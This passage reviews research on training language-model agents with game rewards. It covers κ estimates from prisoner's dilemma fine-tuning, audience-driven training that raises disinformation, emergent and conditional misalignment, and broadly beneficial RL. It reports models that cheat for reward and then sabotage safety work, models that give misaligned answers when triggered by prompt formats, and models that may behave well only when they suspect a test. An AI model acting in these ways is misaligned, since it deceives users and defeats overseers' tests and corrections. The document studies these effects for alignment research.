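In 2024, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi trained language-model agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with rewards that expressed a moral rule. Some rewards depended on the action itself, as in deontological ethics, and others on its consequences, as in utilitarianism. What the agents learned carried over to other simple games. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the test games were too similar to the training game, and the training too long, for the result to establish a general moral tendency.

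The same reward can also produce different strategies in different models. A model card on the site of the model-hosting company FriendliAI describes agents that earned points from the game but lost points for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated. Their training partner played tit for tat. Gemma-2-2B became a strict reciprocator, while Mistral-7B cooperated at least 94% of the time whatever had happened before. A model card is weak evidence, but the result is easy to explain. Both strategies lead to steady cooperation with a tit-for-tat partner and earn the same points, so the reward doesn't favour either, and the model's earlier training may determine which one it learns.

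*Pedagogical Games* provides the best evidence that moral training in games can carry over to other settings. Models trained with moral rewards on purely numerical games, without any moral language, took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments. This happened only with repeated public-goods games whose complexity suited the model's ability. Two-player reciprocity games had no such effect, possibly because a model can do well in them by copying its partner's last move, which is of little use elsewhere.

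Practice on games can also make agents do worse in later ones. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) took agents through a series of increasingly complex games and found that their payoffs in a later public-goods game fell by 27.4%. In a four-player stag hunt, letting agents send a single word raised cooperation from 0% to 48.3%, so a cooperation rate can depend as much on the situation as on the agent.

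### Fine-tuning on Kantian and selfish utility

Lu and colleagues, who had estimated GPT-4o's κ at 0.05, also tried to change it. They used the homo moralis formula with beliefs added:

(1 − κ) × expected payoff against the partner the agent expects + κ × expected payoff if the partner used the agent's own strategy

For the selfish agent they set κ to 0, and for the moral agent to 0.5. The training went like this:

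1. They generated 400 sequential prisoner's dilemmas for each agent, in which the second player sees the first player's move. They chose most of them so that the intended type would act differently from other types, such as altruists.
2. They assumed that partners cooperate as often as human subjects do, which is 33% of the time when moving first, 28% after cooperation and 11% after defection.
3. They calculated the best strategy for each game and wrote out the reasoning.
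4. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to reproduce the reasoning and the answer.

The agents learned by imitation rather than reinforcement, and none trained against another. Lu and colleagues then tested the agents on the same kind of dilemma and on two new games. In the trust game, one player can invest with another, who then returns part of the proceeds or keeps everything. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes an equal or unequal split, and both get very little if the other player refuses.

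| | Original GPT-4o | Selfish training | Moral training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates after its partner has cooperated | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Returns money in the trust game | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Accepts 15 points when refusing leaves it 10 | 54% | 0% | 2% |
| Estimated κ | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.41 |

The moral agent learned more than a habit of cooperating. In one dilemma, a lone defector gets 90, the player it exploits gets 10, and mutual cooperation gives each player 45. Since either player may move first, two players who both cooperate when moving first and defect when moving second would average 50 each, more than the 45 from mutual cooperation. As second mover, the moral agent cooperated only 32% of the time in this dilemma, compared with 100% in the other five, where mutual cooperation was the best rule for both players to follow. The original GPT-4o cooperated 90% of the time in this dilemma.

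The selfish training carried over poorly. A selfish player never returns money in a one-shot trust game, but this agent did so 82% of the time in one version where keeping it would have paid 90 instead of 50. Both trained agents almost always refused 15 points to get 10, although that choice isn't optimal under either utility function. The selfish agent also cooperated every time it moved first. In the dilemma just described, its stated beliefs implied that defecting would earn it about 50 points and cooperating only 27.5. Lu and colleagues suggest that this habit came from training examples in which cooperating first was the best move.

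Simply describing the selfish or Kantian type in GPT-4o's instructions worked less well. With either description, the model still cooperated at high rates and responded little to payoffs.

Lu and colleagues also asked the agents about self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians. The moral agent rated its willingness to buy one at 66 out of 100 when it imagined riding with a relative and 67 with a coworker. The original model's scores were 66 and 71, so moral training changed little. The selfish agent's scores were 20 with a relative and 87.5 with a coworker. The selfish agent's own life was at stake in both cases, so concern for its own payoff can't explain the difference, unless it had begun to count a relative's death as its own loss.

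The last test, a pricing game between two sellers, shows how the agents treat a harmful joint plan. Ordinary competition leads to a price of 1.47, and a monopolist would charge 1.93. The homo moralis formula gives a price of about 1.71 for two sellers with κ = 0.5. But the moral agents charged less than the selfish ones, and when the instructions encouraged competition, they often charged less than 1.47. Lower prices are good for customers, but the moral agents' training objective implies higher ones. These agents may have learned a general association with fairness, although three runs per condition are too few to be sure.

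### Training to win an audience

El and Zou's audience training was a simple form of selection. A model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or news event. Twenty simulated people chose between them, and El and Zou fine-tuned the model on the majority's choice. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's reasons. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

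The table shows how often GPT-4o, acting as judge, found each kind of harm before and after the second kind of training:

| Harm | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
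| Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Harm rose in nine of ten cases, but most of the increases were small. Qwen's misrepresentation of products, for example, rose from roughly 9 to 13 pitches in 1,024. In the one exception, Llama became more popular on social media while spreading less disinformation. Whether winning an audience favours falsehood therefore depends on what the audience likes and what the model was already producing.

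El and Zou tested the models on new products, candidates and events, but only in the tasks used for training. They did not test whether a model that has learned to oversell headphones would also lie about its own mistakes.

### When misconduct spreads

Other experiments have tested whether behaviour learned in one setting spreads to others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then gave dangerous medical advice, lied about facts and praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. MacDiarmid and colleagues found something similar in reinforcement learning the same year. Their models were given text about ways to cheat on tasks, then trained in environments where cheating earned reward. At about the time the models learned to cheat, they also began trying to sabotage safety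 work.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested three remedies, all by fine-tuning on examples instead of by reinforcement.

Diluting the bad examples with harmless ones made misaligned answers rare on ordinary questions, but they still appeared when prompts resembled the bad examples. GPT-4o trained on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. When the instructions asked for answers in a code-like format, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. In another mixture, a fifth of the examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The resulting model behaved badly 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip, but behaved well when the user was bored on a road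 trip.

Harmless training after the bad training worked much better. After 10,000 ordinary conversations, misaligned answers were almost absent on standard questions and occurred 0.41% of the time with the code-like format.

The third remedy is inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour acceptable or expected. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that it greatly reduced the spread of misconduct in reinforcement learning at Anthropic. In one test by Dubiński and colleagues, GPT-4.1 was trained to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, under instructions that asked for them. Repeating those instructions later produced misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time if the training answers came from another model, and 11.6% if they came from GPT-4.1 itself. In other tests, a harmless instruction with similar wording also triggered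 misaligned answers, and sometimes so did one with the opposite meaning. Including written reasoning in the training data reduced the effect but did not remove it.

These models have learned more than a single move, but what they learned is too narrow to be a disposition. The cheating that spread among Vaid's agents was also tied to context. A model that learned to exploit partners in a negotiation game might therefore pass a general safety test and still behave badly whenever a task looked like a negotiation. Testers who know the format of the training prompts could check for this by reusing it.

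### Good behaviour can spread too

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues ran the opposite experiment at OpenAI (*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, 2026). They replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement-learning data with realistic conversations and rewarded fifteen traits, including honesty, fairness and openness to correction. A comparison model had the same amount of training on ordinary data.

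The trained model did better on 44 of 53 outside tests of safety and benefit. Its scores across all 53 were 9.1 percentage points higher on average. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, and the model did significantly worse on three tests. When the extra conversations covered only health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On programming tasks that a model could pass only by cheating, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 13.6% to 40%.

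Rewarding the same conversations for general helpfulness produced no significant improvement, so the change came from what the reward favoured rather than the topics. The model also refused more often than the comparison model, in 23.9% of safety tests against 13.2%. But on questions that both models answered, it did better on 19 of 20 tests.

To test whether the behaviour would last, Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned the model to give bad medical advice. Its score on a set of alignment questions dropped by 0.07, compared with 0.46 for a model that had not had reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that this comparison can't separate the effect of rewarding good traits from that of a lot of reinforcement learning in general. If the amount of reinforcement learning explains the difference, long training in competitive games could make bad habits just as hard to remove.

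### How far to trust estimates of κ

The fine-tuning results support Lu and colleagues' warning against reading much into values of κ. The agent they trained to be selfish had a higher estimated κ than the original GPT-4o, and no value of κ explains why it refused 15 points. One reason they suggest is that κ is hard to estimate when an agent expects others to behave much as it does, because the selfish and universalised parts of the formula are then nearly the same.

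The moral agent expected about 90% of partners to return its cooperation in most of the dilemmas. A selfish player with that belief would also cooperate when moving first, so only the agent's choices as second mover, when it gave up points after seeing its partner cooperate, are good evidence against selfishness.

The small margins of error can also mislead. GPT-4o's κ has a standard error of 0.014, but this reflects repeated answers to the same prompts. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) cites studies in which models' moral verdicts changed between samples and with superficial changes in wording. A margin of error that accounted for different wordings would probably be wider.

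Recognising the game can distort the estimate much more. Suppose a model recognises the prisoner's dilemma in 80% of tests and cooperates because its training text describes cooperation as admirable, but defects in the other 20%. In the game with payoffs 7, 5, 3 and 2, a homo moralis that cooperates 80% of the time has a κ of about 0.56. An experimenter would therefore report a κ of 0.56, even though the model's κ is 0 when it doesn't recognise the game.

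Disguising the game helps, as Piche and colleagues did by renaming the moves, but a capable model may recognise the payoffs anyway. Even if it doesn't recognise the game, it may behave well because it suspects it is being tested. Jagadeesh and colleagues checked for this by using data from real users in 16 of their 53 tests. The trained model still did better on 14 of the 16, but by only 3.6 points on average. The overall average implies a gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37. Suspicion of a test could explain part of this gap, though the tests based on real data may have left less room for improvement.

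An estimate of κ is more trustworthy if it predicts choices both in a game that wasn't used to estimate it and in ordinary work that involves the same trade-off without points or players. For example, an agent that arranges deliveries might be able to save its user a little by causing another customer a long delay. None of the estimates so far has passed such a test.

### Character and reinforcement

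Some researchers think games matter less than what a model learned before it played them. Jagadeesh and colleagues summarise the "persona selection" view of Marks and colleagues (2026), which holds that a model learns from human writing to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this view, training has broad effects when it changes that character and narrow effects when it changes only how the character performs a task.

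This would explain why training a model on insecure code can lead it to praise Nazis, and why rewarding honesty about health can reduce cheating in code. There is also some evidence that character can survive later training. Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents that explained the reasons for good behaviour. This worked better in new situations than demonstrations alone, and some of the benefit lasted through further reinforcement learning.

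But models don't reliably act on a good character when doing so lowers their payoff. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) placed models in repeated social dilemmas with an explicit moral context and found that they often failed to act morally, particularly when it was against their own interests. Piche and colleagues' models became greedy despite earlier training to be helpful.

Ordinary post-training was associated with less cooperation in the long games run by Liu and colleagues, and it also seems to make cooperation depend more on the return from contributing. In their public-goods game, with forty past rounds visible, when each player's return on a contributed unit fell from 0.8 to 0.4, cooperation fell from 60% to 57% in base models and from 42% to 31% in models at the final stage of training. Lu and colleagues found that o3-mini and o4-mini, two small OpenAI models optimised for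 science and coding, hardly ever cooperated in the games where GPT-4o nearly always did. These models differ from GPT-4o in more than their reasoning training, so that training may not be the only cause.

The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Reinforcement clearly can overcome a cooperative character inside the game that supplies the reward. The evidence for character mostly concerns how far a change spreads outside the training tasks, which Piche and colleagues did not test. No published experiment appears to have measured how honest and fair a language model is in unrelated work after it became greedy through self-play.

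Such an experiment could also test the persona view. One group of models would train on their own reward without explanation, while a second group would first read that ruthless play is part of the game. If the persona view is right, the second group should become just as greedy in the game as the first but stay more honest elsewhere. The testers would then have to repeat the explanation in an unrelated task, since Dubiński and colleagues found that such wording can bring the misconduct back.
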